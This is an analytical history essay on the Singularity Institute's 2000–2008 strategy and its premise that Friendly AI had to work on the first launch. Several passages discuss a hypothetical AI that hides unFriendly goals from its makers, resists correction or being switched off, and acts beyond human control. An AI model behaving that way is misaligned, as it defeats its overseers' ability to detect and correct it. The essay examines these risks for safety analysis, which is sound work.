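# How the no-retries premise shaped the Singularity Institute's strategy, 2000 to 2008

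## What did the Singularity Institute mean by getting Friendly AI right the first time?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that set out to build an artificial intelligence smarter than any human and to make sure that it would be good for people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky incorporated it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Through the 2000s its writers, especially Yudkowsky, held that the first AI to surpass humans had to be safe before anyone turned it on, because nobody would get a second attempt. They also held firm views on how to do AI research, whether to race other projects and what to keep secret. How much of that strategy the claim about a second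 attempt can support depends on exactly what the claim was.

The Institute was tiny and relied on donations from individuals. It gained tax-exempt status in April 2001. In May 2004 it used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to seek donors willing to match up to $10,000, all of it towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, its research fellow. One person had pledged $2,000 by then. Larger sums came in the winter of 2005–2006, when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of other people's donations.

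The Singularity Institute at first applied the demand to get Friendly AI right the first time to an AI it planned to build itself. Timelines reports that the Institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 give its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In an April 2001 announcement, preserved as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described the long-term aim as to "directly implement the Singularity", meaning the creation, by technology, of intelligence greater than human. The blogger Nova (2004), in *The Singularity Institute*, copied a line from the Institute's website that described it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". In 2007 the mission became "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", with a further clause about supporting a community of researchers. The words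 "safe" and "stable" were new, but the intention to build the AI went back to Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* of January 2000, which proposed speeding up AI development with a target date of 2010.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of some 280 pages, including the glossary, on how to design an AI's goals so that it would stay benevolent.

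Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can reason and learn across domains as a human can, unlike a chess machine. The 2007 mission statement uses the term. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote about "human-equivalent" and "transhuman" minds instead, and admitted that human-equivalence was an "ambiguous and arguable" notion.

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. It can start well below human ability. The closest thing to one in 2001 was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted largely of rules of thumb that could rewrite other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. Many of the rewritten rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded those and carried on. Yudkowsky counted it as a first attempt at a seed AI, though one with no general intelligence.

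If the loop of self-improvement runs fast enough, it produces a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours. (The glossary has "days or hours", but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The reasons given for expecting such speed were that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, that an AI can add hardware to itself, and that each gain in ability helps produce the next.

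Friendly AI was the Institute's name for an AI that benefits humans, does not harm them, and stays that way as it grows more capable. Yudkowsky applied the requirement to every AI able to make real-world plans, however far past human level it might later go. This rules out safeguards that work only because the AI is not intelligent enough to get around them or because its makers have given it false beliefs, since they fail once the AI is clever enough to see through them.

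Launch is the point after which the makers can no longer stop or correct the AI's self-improvement. It need not coincide with the start of a takeoff. Yudkowsky described AIs that would halt and ask for directions if their improvement suddenly accelerated. If that safeguard worked, a takeoff would have begun, but the project would not yet have launched the AI.

### The table of 2001

The clearest early statement of the no-retries premise is the last row of a table in the second chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky set two lists of assumptions side by side and called both "conservative", one by the standards of people who forecast technology, the other by the standards of people who have to design a Friendly AI. In paraphrase:

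| Matter | Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and in need of human help or real-world trials | Fast and self-directed, with no human input to count on |
| Where takeoff can begin | Close to human intelligence | In a self-modifying program without general intelligence |
| Speed | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
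| What Friendliness must survive | Small changes in the AI's mind | Drastic changes |
| Power | The AI needs human cooperation | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Errors | People can switch off a faulty first version | The first version to pass human level can have no error beyond recovery |

Nanotechnology here means the ability to build objects to atomic specification. In the original wording of the bottom row, the forecaster is reassured that "someone can always pull the plug on the first version if something goes wrong". The opposing entry is "Get it right the first time", explained as "Zero nonrecoverable errors necessary in first version to reach transhumanity".

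The table lists assumptions without arguing from one to the next, but the bottom row plainly depends on the ones above it. Nobody could pull the plug because the whole ascent might be over in an afternoon, no human need be involved while it happened, and the resulting AI would not depend on anyone's electricity. Under the forecaster's assumptions, switching the AI off looks much more feasible, though still not certain to work. In a second table, Yudkowsky added the assumption that an AI bent on hiding its unFriendly thoughts would probably succeed, and people do not switch off a machine that seems to be behaving. Still, as it stood in 2001, the no-retries premise was closer to a consequence of several other assumptions, chiefly speed, than to an independent axiom.

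The word "nonrecoverable" limits the row's requirement to avoiding mistakes that could not be corrected later, so the program did not have to be flawless. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Yudkowsky called programmer error "nearly certain", and the second table lists fundamental philosophical mistakes by the programmers among the things to design for. His glossary distinguishes a failure of Friendliness from a catastrophic failure. A failure of Friendliness is any mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to do something unFriendly, and it may be repairable. A catastrophic failure causes the AI "to stop wanting to be Friendly", and it destroys or bypasses the machinery that would have corrected the other mistakes.

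Suppose the programmers have given their AI a wrong idea of what people want in some situation. If the AI treats its current goals as a best guess at something it is still trying to learn, it can notice the conflict, ask, and change. If it treats them as correct by definition, it has no reason to accept correction and some reason to resist it. The first AI's error can be fixed after launch even if it is much larger than the second's, which nobody can fix. The programmers could therefore be wrong about a good deal if they got right what Yudkowsky called structure, the part of the design that makes an AI want to learn what Friendliness is. This is why he put so much weight on structure and comparatively little on the list of things the AI should and should not do.

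Under the glossary's definition, an error is unrecoverable when the AI has lost its will to be Friendly. This leaves a gap, because an AI that still has that will could misjudge a fact and do something irreversible. Yudkowsky called this a "nonmalicious mistake" and did not treat it as a catastrophic failure of Friendliness. The AI would correct its behavior afterwards, but that would not undo the harm, which could be severe. Reading "no second attempt" as "no irreversible harm" therefore holds the Institute to a stricter standard than its own text did.

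### A safety margin or a forecast

The right-hand column lists design assumptions rather than predictions, a distinction Yudkowsky explained with a toll bridge. Someone estimating the bridge's revenue is being conservative if he assumes half the expected traffic, while someone designing the bridge is being conservative if she assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Neither is predicting the actual traffic. The engineer plans for trucks because a bridge that can carry them can also carry a minivan, but a bridge built for minivans may not hold trucks. By the same reasoning, an AI that stays Friendly through an overnight ascent, with access to nanotechnology, would probably stay Friendly while running a city's traffic lights.

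He supported this with a calculation about stakes. A traffic-control AI could affect the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions. By strict arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1% chance of the second should weigh as much as a certainty of the first. (A few million times a thousand is a few billion, so this holds for people now alive. Counting the future generations he also had in mind would give the second case more weight.) He added that he was not a strict arithmetical utilitarian and wanted only to make the qualitative point that planners should consider how much is at stake as well as what is likely.

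On this reading, the no-retries premise is a safety margin. People can accept it without believing in a hard takeoff, as long as they think one is a real possibility and the extra design work is manageable. Yudkowsky suggested that this work "may not cost as much as you expect". He also recognized that assumptions can be so pessimistic that they make the problem insoluble, and he doubted that any training could hold if the system was stupid enough when it took off. So even choosing the worst case in the table required some judgement about what is plausible.

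A few pages later, Yudkowsky writes that he pictures an extremely powerful AI and an ultrarapid takeoff partly because this is the conservative assumption and the one with the highest stakes, but also because "I think it's actually the most likely scenario". His default is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. His support for this forecast in that passage is thin. He appeals to the dynamics of self-improvement and points to a companion work on seed AI, but gives no probability or measured rate of improvement. Preparing for a scenario as a precaution is consistent with predicting it, but the two need different evidence, and it is easy to slide from the first to the second without noticing.

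The difference hardly matters for the design of an AI, since either version is a reason to build in the capacity to recover from error. It matters much more for strategy. Suppose the chance of a hard takeoff is 1%. That is ample reason to spend another year on safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether to hurry to finish ahead of a careless rival, because hurrying carries its own small chance of the same disaster through a botched launch. Both hurrying and waiting risk catastrophe, so the size of the stakes can't decide between them, and someone has to estimate which catastrophe is likelier. As with the toll bridge, which assumption is the cautious one depends on the decision being made.

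The Institute did compare the risk of developing Friendly AI with the risks of the alternatives. In the FAQ at the back of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky granted that nothing is perfectly safe but maintained that trying hard to develop Friendly AI was "safer than any alternate strategy", including waiting. He argued for this position in a separate chapter on policy. He even allowed that a project might launch an AI less thoroughly Friendly than it would like, if the risk of doing so was small compared with the risk of a war fought with nanotechnology or of someone else's unFriendly AI. These are claims about relative likelihood, which a safety margin cannot establish.

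### Four conclusions and a test

Over the decade the Institute defended four pieces of strategic advice alongside the premise:

- A project should not build a capable AI first and fix its goals or safety later.
- Programmers should not run unsafe prototypes of a self-improving AI, even as experiments.
- Those who understand the problem should build Friendly AI themselves, ahead of rival projects.
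- Anyone who works out how to build an AGI should withhold the design.

One way to find out how much the premise contributes to each conclusion is to list all the argument's premises and ask whether a reasonable person could accept this one and still reject the conclusion. If so, the argument also relies on another assumption, and the next step is to identify it and check whether the Institute gave any grounds for it.

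If nobody can repair a bridge after it opens, it is hard to argue against inspecting it first, unless you believe that inspections find nothing or don't mind if the bridge falls down. But many sensible people could accept that repairs are impossible and still object to opening the bridge before a rival firm upstream opens its own. To persuade them, you would have to show that the rival's bridge is worse, that drivers would use it anyway, that opening ours first would keep them off it, and that rushing would not weaken ours. All of that might be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that repairs are impossible.

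Failing the test doesn't discredit an argument, since almost any practical advice needs more than one premise. It draws attention to assumptions that people on both sides may have left unexamined. The test is worth applying twice to the Institute's arguments, once treating the no-retries premise as a safety margin and once as a forecast, because a conclusion that holds if the premise is a forecast may not hold if it is a safety margin.

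MIRI's later history suggests that this question matters. On its current website, MIRI describes its founding goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It now expects human extinction by default if companies build such an AI before anyone has solved how to align it with human interests, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the error. It calls for AI development to stop until that problem is solved.

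## What was the Institute's plan before it accepted that a launch could fail?

Yudkowsky wanted to accelerate AI before the Institute existed. According to Timelines, he was twenty when he posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, almost seven months before there was an organization to carry it out. He already believed that humanity could lose everything in a single disaster, and his first rule for choosing between futures was "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently." But he expected that disaster to come from nanotechnology, and he hoped AI would prevent it.

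He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently prevented the Singularity. A war fought with nanotechnology could do that. A superintelligent AI that killed everyone would not strictly qualify, because the AI would still exist and the Singularity would have happened. His definition therefore did not cover a launch that went wrong, though he added that widespread war and billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

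### An industry first, then a mind

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to write. Volunteers would therefore build the core of it, which he called Aicore, as open-source software, and companies would supply most of the rest because it would be profitable. He wanted to sell programmers a clever debugging tool, and later to give ordinary software a little common sense. He didn't want to sell artificial experts, because he thought that promise had repeatedly ruined AI's reputation with investors. A new programming language, Flare, would come first, since it was easier to build and far easier to explain, and it would bring in users and credibility.

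Each release of Aicore would move closer to the design of a seed AI. The last stage was a research project called Elisson, which would draw on the industry's tools and programmers. Once Elisson looked capable enough, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days and run it. Ideally, the Institute would already have a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement for the AI to use. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would master the technology in a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread across the world, disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. His description of this stage focuses on hardware and secrecy, with little about the AI's goals.

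He worried about the board of directors. In his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI is ready to run, and the funders on the board lose their nerve or start demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", rules like those that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. He listed "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks that a mature leadership had to take. He thought questions about the AI's goals belonged to the engineers who understood it best, because such people were unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal. Open source also helped, because if the code, the accounts and the contacts were available to the staff, the engineers could leave and start another institute.

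The research strategy was more modest. Yudkowsky wrote that a transhuman AI would require more genius than any previous breakthrough, but he thought the ideas he already had were enough to plan on. He counted only one earlier attempt to build a whole mind, Lenat's Eurisko, and found this comforting because it left no long history of failure to explain. Supporting studies in cognitive science would go ahead mainly where a foundation offered money that the Institute couldn't spend on anything more urgent.

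Yudkowsky planned to aim publicity first at potential recruits. He expected at most one reader in a thousand to be helpful, and wanted to find those people through outlets such as the technology site Slashdot and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. Silicon Valley would come next. He would leave the general public until it was going to notice anyway, and was inclined to let the Singularity happen without ever becoming a political issue, if that was possible. Introductory articles could leave out alarming details, as long as a reader who later learned the whole story would not feel deceived. If governments tried to restrict AI, the project should be ready to move abroad or continue anonymously.

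Large parts of this plan lasted eight months. Timelines dates the notice declaring them obsolete to 1 September 2000. In a copy of the *Plan* last changed in April 2001, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources, so an AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would do the work in three stages, and the Institute did not at that point plan to use open-source methods. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected. He dropped open source because he thought he could manage without the volunteers, and he did not cite fear of what others might do with the code.

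### The nanotechnology deadline

The hurry came from a forecast that Yudkowsky had been defending on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, since at least March 1999. His numbers survive in a reply by den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, who quoted them on 25 March in order to dispute them. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". The dates he attached to this differ little from those in the *Plan* nine months later:

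| Event | Quoted by den Otter, March 1999 | *The Plan to Singularity*, January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | 2020 most realistic, 2006 at best | 2020 at the current pace, 2005 to 2010 if the plan worked |
| Nanotechnology | War before 2015, 2003 at the earliest | Even odds of the technology by 2010, or sooner |
| Superintelligence that starts from a human mind | 2040 most realistic, 2025 at the earliest | Copying a mind into a computer by 2040 |

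The *Plan* estimates when each technology would arrive at the current pace, if nobody made a special effort and none of the others came first. Yudkowsky used these dates to work out which technologies he could get developed before nanotechnology. AI was some ten years behind nanotechnology but, he thought, easy to speed up with money and programmers. Copying a human mind was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he gave up on it as a rescue. He had the same objection to raising human intelligence by other means. "Well, I'm in a bigger hurry," Yudkowsky (1999) told a correspondent who preferred that route, in a post of 5 April.

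The war did not happen by 2015, and it has not happened since. The whole case for haste depended on his dates, though he had said that they were guesses and that he found it hard to picture how the descent into war would happen.

Den Otter accused Yudkowsky of overrating nanotechnology, which den Otter called fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and of underrating what a superintelligence could do. Den Otter wanted to delay the Singularity, almost whatever the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself, and to wait it out on Mars if necessary. Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day that the chance of escaping to Mars was effectively zero. Given "a choice between ravenous goo and a Power", meaning between runaway self-copying machines and a superintelligent being, he would choose the Power, because it might turn out to be benevolent and the goo would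 not. He concluded that it was better to create an AI Power "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

This argument about relative odds depends heavily on how bad the alternative is. Billy Brown (1999), who joined the thread a day later, quoted Yudkowsky as saying that how the Powers would treat us was "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but that the good outcome was ten times likelier than all other happy endings combined. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving without an early seed AI. If he was right, accepting even odds would be a terrible bet, though it would be a good one if humanity were otherwise likely to die out. Neither man had much evidence for his view of humanity's chances without such an AI.

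In 1999, Yudkowsky saw speed as a reason to relax, whereas in the 2001 table it is a reason for designers to be careful. In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) disagreed with another member who described the Singularity as a sea of turmoil that people might not survive. He wrote that with open-source seed AI code, a planetary computer network and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". He expected much the same thing in 2001, but in 1999 he saw no great need to prepare for it.

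### Kinder because smarter?

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that its founders had wanted to accelerate AI because they expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. That is hard to reconcile with a founding mission that already contained the word "Friendly", or with a book-length design for Friendliness a year later. It is also hard to reconcile with the coin flip, since someone sure that greater intelligence brings greater morality would not put the odds at fifty-fifty.

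Part of the answer is that Yudkowsky in 1999 did not assume a moral AI would keep people alive. He pressed den Otter on whether den Otter was certain that morality is subjective and that his own was correct. If there is a moral truth to discover, a far better mind might discover it, and that truth might not favor us. On the same day Yudkowsky (1999) discussed, apparently in earnest, when a superintelligence might have reason to preserve "a suboptimal humanity", and wrote that in that case he would kill himself to free his share of the resources. Someone with this view could trust a superintelligence to do right without knowing whether humans would survive it.

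The *Plan* contains traces of the same trust that good judgement would come with ability. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". He doubted it mattered whether a grown-up mind had begun as a baby human or a baby AI. He wasn't worried about others misusing his published ideas for Aicore, because he thought anyone bright enough to build it without his help was bright enough to choose a sensible course.

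During 2000 the trust became more qualified. In January Yudkowsky was still arguing that without Powers a "nanowar" would wipe us out, and that an even chance of a very good outcome was plenty to be excited about. By March, in a further argument with den Otter over whether anyone can specify an AI's goals at all, Yudkowsky offered 70% as a reasonable upper bound on the chance of success. In October the Institute's website gave a confident yes to the question of whether transhumans would be friendly to humanity, but only "with respect to our proposed AI design". The claim was now about a particular design, which is a different thing from a claim about intelligence in general. (The word in the mission could be slightly later than the founding, since organizations file tax returns after the year they cover.)

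By 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, Yudkowsky treated Friendliness as something programmers had to build and could get wrong. So MIRI's explanation fits the ideas its main founder brought with him, but it fits the Institute's publications less and less well from its first autumn on. Even so, Yudkowsky still thought in 2001 that going ahead was safer than waiting.

Yudkowsky later remembered his old view as more confident than even odds. In December 2004 he wrote, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004), that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", meaning superintelligences. He may have been thinking of a time before or after his exchange with den Otter, or he may have simplified. Either way, the post shows that he had publicly renounced the belief by then, well before he told the story of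 how he lost it.

### Late 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky recalled looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had made in 1997. He realized that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, the AI he had proposed and intended to build would have killed everyone. He refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought that would flatter him, but he also refused to take comfort in never having had any code to run.

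By his account, he had for some time allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake and had argued carefully for accepting it, but he had not really believed that it could happen to him. Even after admitting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he had assumed that if people survived there would be a Singularity, and that it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". This part of the recollection closely matches the *Plan*, in which the only way to fail is never to reach the Singularity.

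Yudkowsky wrote that in late 2002 he understood that a project could be the best of all those available, follow every rule of good science and still kill everyone. He stopped judging his own project against its rivals. He had not known enough to judge the risk he was taking, so he could have been saved only by refusing to go on until he knew positively that it was safe. He therefore decided to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build an AI.

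Yudkowsky wrote that if you tell AGI researchers "I'm not ready to write code," your status drops "like a depleted uranium balloon". They respected people who had code, and gave some credit to people who said they would write it once they had funding. They gave none to someone who meant to build an AGI, admitted that he couldn't yet, and was working on what he was missing. Yudkowsky admitted that he had flinched from saying it himself, partly because he feared how others would react and partly because he had absorbed the same attitude, but he mainly blamed the delay on never having felt that failure could really happen. He named no donor or colleague who left him over it. One commenter on the essay did remark scornfully that a position which never produces anything to evaluate can never lose. That is a fair complaint about the method, whether or not his reasons for stopping were good.

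This account is Yudkowsky's recollection, six years later, of how he changed his mind, in an essay meant to teach a lesson. Another reader of the essay found a less dramatic mailing-list post from 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organizations pursue human intelligence enhancement. He offered them his ideas, provided that someone found at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way past the drug regulators. He thought nobody would, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking", a reference to the steady growth of computing power. These were his reasons for having an institute for AI. The reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote the post before or after the realization, and its content doesn't settle the question. If he wrote it afterward, he still had his old sense of a deadline.

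The evidence from the following spring is just as ambiguous. Timelines summarizes an update that Yudkowsky sent on 30 April 2003 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other radical technology. He wanted an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. He might have made these plans because he had decided he wasn't ready, but he might also have made them if he was simply recruiting for an AI project. The Institute also canceled Flare, a programming language, in 2003. That fits a halt, though a small charity could have had other reasons. This evidence is consistent with the essay, but we have only his word for the date and suddenness of the change.

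In 1999, Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI as fast as possible, although he gave it no better than even odds of being benevolent. The technology he feared then was nanotechnology. He took the possibility of a failed launch to heart about three years later, though the date is less clear than the order of events, and he still wanted to build an AI. Fear of a failed launch therefore can't be the only source of the Institute's wish to build AI, or of its hurry. He may have found better reasons afterwards for an aim he already had. But after arguing in January 2000 that the danger of a permanent loss was a reason to go faster, he argued in late 2002 that it was a reason to stop, having changed his mind about which technology could cause it.

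## Why did it reject building an AI first and correcting it later?

Most software is released with faults, which its makers fix as users complain. AI research developed much the same habit. The 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which contains the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial intelligence", listed self-improvement among its topics. It did not mention safety, even to dismiss it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter he wrote in 2006 for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He thought most of the field still did not see safety as part of the problem half a century after Dartmouth.

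Build-then-fix means developing a capable AI first and dealing with its goals later, which a project might do in two ways. It might repair the AI after launch, when the AI is already improving itself beyond anyone's control. Or it might build the AI by whatever method works, hold it short of launch, and add Friendliness just before letting it go. The Institute rejected both plans. The no-retries premise rules out repair after launch, but it leaves the second plan open. To reject that one, the Institute also had to claim that nobody can add Friendliness to a finished design.

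### Repair after launch

Launch is by definition the point after which nobody can correct an AI, so a plan to correct it after launch comes close to contradicting itself. Anyone who favors the plan has to deny that such a point will ever come. Yudkowsky expected it to come because programmers could not modify a superhumanly intelligent AI without its consent, and an AI whose goals had gone wrong might resist the programmers and would probably win. It might also act so fast that the harm was complete before anyone had decided to intervene.

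The conclusion holds whether the no-retries premise is a forecast or a safety margin. Even a team that thinks a hard takeoff is merely possible shouldn't rely entirely on being able to repair its AI later, and this restriction alone doesn't stop the team from developing the AI in the meantime.

The Institute still wanted the AI to correct its own mistakes after launch. Yudkowsky imagined that Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, had lived before Copernicus, and that programmers of the time had built an AGI. They would have told it that the Sun goes round the Earth. The AI could have discovered this was wrong, as long as the programmers understood inference better than astronomy.

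### Adding Friendliness at the end

A team could accept all this, promise not to launch until its AI is Friendly, and still want to build the AI first. This plan leaves the preparation until late, but it is consistent with the no-retries premise because the team would be getting its one attempt right.

Yudkowsky objected partly because the mathematics and techniques of Friendly AI would take years to develop, so a project that turned to them only when its AI was ready would have none to add. He also thought the finished design might be unable to accommodate them. He wrote that Friendliness is "not a module you can instantly invent" when it is needed and then bolt on to a polished design that otherwise stays the same.

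The objections about time and design support different advice. If time were the only difficulty, one group could build the AI while another worked out Friendliness, and whoever finished first could wait. Only the objection about design implies that the choice of technique matters from the beginning.

Yudkowsky gave two examples of techniques that had become powerful through decades of slow adjustment. A neural network learns by changing the strengths of many connections until its outputs match the examples it has seen. Its users had no idea how it made its decisions, and he thought it would be hard to make those decisions understandable. In evolutionary programming, a computer generates variants of a program, keeps the ones that score best on some test, and varies those again. The resulting code usually does what its makers ask under the conditions they tested, but it may also do things they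 didn't ask for. He called evolutionary programming "intrinsically unsuited" to Friendly AI.

The verdict was so strong because his kind of AI would rewrite itself repeatedly, and every version had to pass on exactly the same goals. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later made a similar point in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* about the many self-modifications that must all avoid catastrophe. If each rewrite preserves the goals with probability *p*, and failures are independent, then *n* rewrites preserve them with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per rewrite, the goals survive a hundred rewrites only about 37% of the time. For the goals to have a 99% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, each rewrite could have at most about a one in 100,000 chance of failure. Real failures would probably not be independent, and a well-designed AI might catch some of its own.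 Even so, code that works "most of the time" is a poor foundation for such a project.

This is a better argument against letting an AI use evolution to rewrite itself than against using evolution to make the first version. An evolved AI could in principle switch to a more exact method before launch. But it would still have whatever goals evolution had given it when it switched, and its makers might not know what those were.

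Yudkowsky also qualified the argument by presenting the need for exact preservation as a feature of Friendly AI "as I have proposed it", and the incompatibility with existing techniques as his current view. Someone with a different proposal for making AI safe could reject the requirement and still accept the no-retries premise.

His analogy was the Y2K problem. Programmers had written software that stored years as two digits and could not handle the year 2000 properly. It was very expensive to fix because nobody had planned for the later requirement, but people did fix it before the deadline. The example is therefore evidence that adding something late is expensive, while the Institute's conclusion depended on it being impossible, or at least so unlikely to work that no sensible project would rely on it.

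Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario was that researchers would have a catalog of mature, powerful and public AI techniques that couldn't be used for Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. He thought growing computer power made this more likely, because the more computation researchers have, the less they need to understand what they are building. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding. A team willing to use any method that works is quite likely to end up with one it doesn't understand, and would then have to add Friendliness to it.

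### A module that passes its tests

The chapter describes something very like a bolt-on module. In 2001, Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, proposed building fairly simple machines that would learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values. The more complex machines would, in effect, be rewarded for making people happy.

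Yudkowsky replied that many different rules can fit the same training examples. While the AI is weak, it can only get people to smile by doing the tasks they give it, so it looks well behaved. Once it can rearrange matter on a large scale, it might satisfy the same rule by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. He supported this with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified a hundred photographs that the researchers had held back, then failed in the Pentagon's own tests. It turned out that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. (Yudkowsky noted that he could find no first-hand report and that the story might be apocryphal.)

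In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, a blog post on the dispute, Hibbard told him not to assume "such a poor implementation of my idea" that it couldn't make distinctions obvious to people. Hibbard had also revised the proposal by 2004, so that human expressions of agreement would help train the machine to recognize happiness. His complaint is fair against the tank story, since a clever AI would surely know a face from a drawing, but the AI could still have a goal that either would satisfy. In the chapter, Yudkowsky similarly answers the idea that the AI will realize what its programmers meant. He writes that "The code *is* the AI," so the AI doesn't receive its code as instructions that it can hand back if they are wrong.

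The smiling faces example is a strong argument against trusting tests done before launch, but a weaker one against adding Friendliness late. A project that worked on Friendliness from the start would also have to move its AI from tested conditions into untested ones, and it would be better off only if it could understand the AI's goals without relying on tests. The argument for starting early therefore depends largely on whether designing for Friendliness early makes goals easier to understand, and Yudkowsky had no working example to show that it does.

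### What could wait in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had allowed programmers to do more of the work late. He distinguished three things: content, the knowledge that lets an AI make a particular decision correctly; acquisition, its ability to learn Friendliness; and structure, which makes it want to learn Friendliness. Programmers could supply much of the content late by answering the AI's questions about real and imaginary decisions. He thought even someone answering on gut instinct might succeed if the structure was good enough. He suspected that acquisition was harder than structure in absolute terms, but builders had to solve the general problem of learning anyway to make an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness.

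Structure is harder to leave until the end, partly because of one of the book's design assumptions: if an AI understands its own goal system, a change to its goals will last through self-improvement only if the AI's beliefs about those goals reflect the change. Suppose a programmer gives a nearly finished AI a rule against deceiving people. When the AI next redesigns itself, it works from its own understanding of its purpose. If that understanding doesn't include the new rule, the AI has no reason to keep the rule.

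A less capable AI might keep the rule because it couldn't rewrite itself so thoroughly. Yudkowsky listed "self-opaque neural nets", networks that the AI can't see into, among the things that might make training persist, but he told designers not to count on it. Opacity hid the AI's goals from the programmers, but for a while it might also keep the AI from changing them.

None of this proves that programmers can never add structure to a finished AI. If they could find the AI's understanding of its own goals, they could change that too. But the relevant parts of the AI would have to be readable, and someone who builds an AI by any method that works has done nothing to ensure that they are.

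The Institute's objection to evolving AIs grew stronger over the same years. In 2001 Yudkowsky considered proposals to raise diverse populations of AIs that would interact and evolve, and said only that this would make Friendliness "substantially more difficult". Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his paper about what a Friendly AI should aim at, gave ironic instructions for the easier problem of wiping out humanity. One was to find a few things that work, without necessarily knowing why, and tack them together into a self-improving AI. Another was to use a self-modifying design that keeps no fixed target, such as directed evolution.

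The direction of these passages fits his growing fear of a failed launch, though they concern slightly different uses of evolution and so don't track a single opinion getting stronger. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled convincing an admirer of evolutionary algorithms that choosing the right measure of fitness would not be enough. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 blog post, he described how an AI built on shallow insight might change itself haphazardly, with its values drifting for a time and then freezing. If that is right, programmers' chance to add the right goals may end before the AI seems finished to them.

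### A team that cannot read its own AI

Suppose a team has trained a neural network that can do most of the team's research. The team has not launched it and can still switch it off. The AI gives excellent answers when the programmers ask about its goals, but when they look inside, they find billions of numbers and nothing they can recognize as a goal.

The no-retries premise gives the developers a good reason not to launch. They may have built a Friendly AI, but they can't tell, and an unFriendly one clever enough to hide its goals might give the same answers. They could keep the AI switched off, rather than throw it away, while they spend several years learning to read the network or try to train a more transparent AI to do the same work.

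If nobody can add Friendliness to a design that wasn't made for it, though, all of this is a waste of time, and the team should start again with a method that lets it see the AI's goals and preserve them through each rewrite. Starting again demands far more work than not launching, and the recommendation to do so comes entirely from the added assumption.

Suppose the assumption is only probably true. If trying to repair the AI would take two years and starting over would take ten, trying the repair first takes less time on average if it has more than a one-in-five chance of working. With a one-in-three chance, the average is about eight years and eight months, since two times in three the team spends two years on the repair and then ten on the new AI. On those numbers, even a pessimist about late repair might try it.

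The calculation leaves out the worst case, in which the team wrongly thinks it has repaired the AI. A team would be strongly tempted to accept a machine that nearly works, especially after years of effort, and under the no-retries premise a false success is much worse than a failure the team recognizes. This risk is a better reason for starting again than the claim that late repair is impossible, because it requires only that a repair be hard to check.

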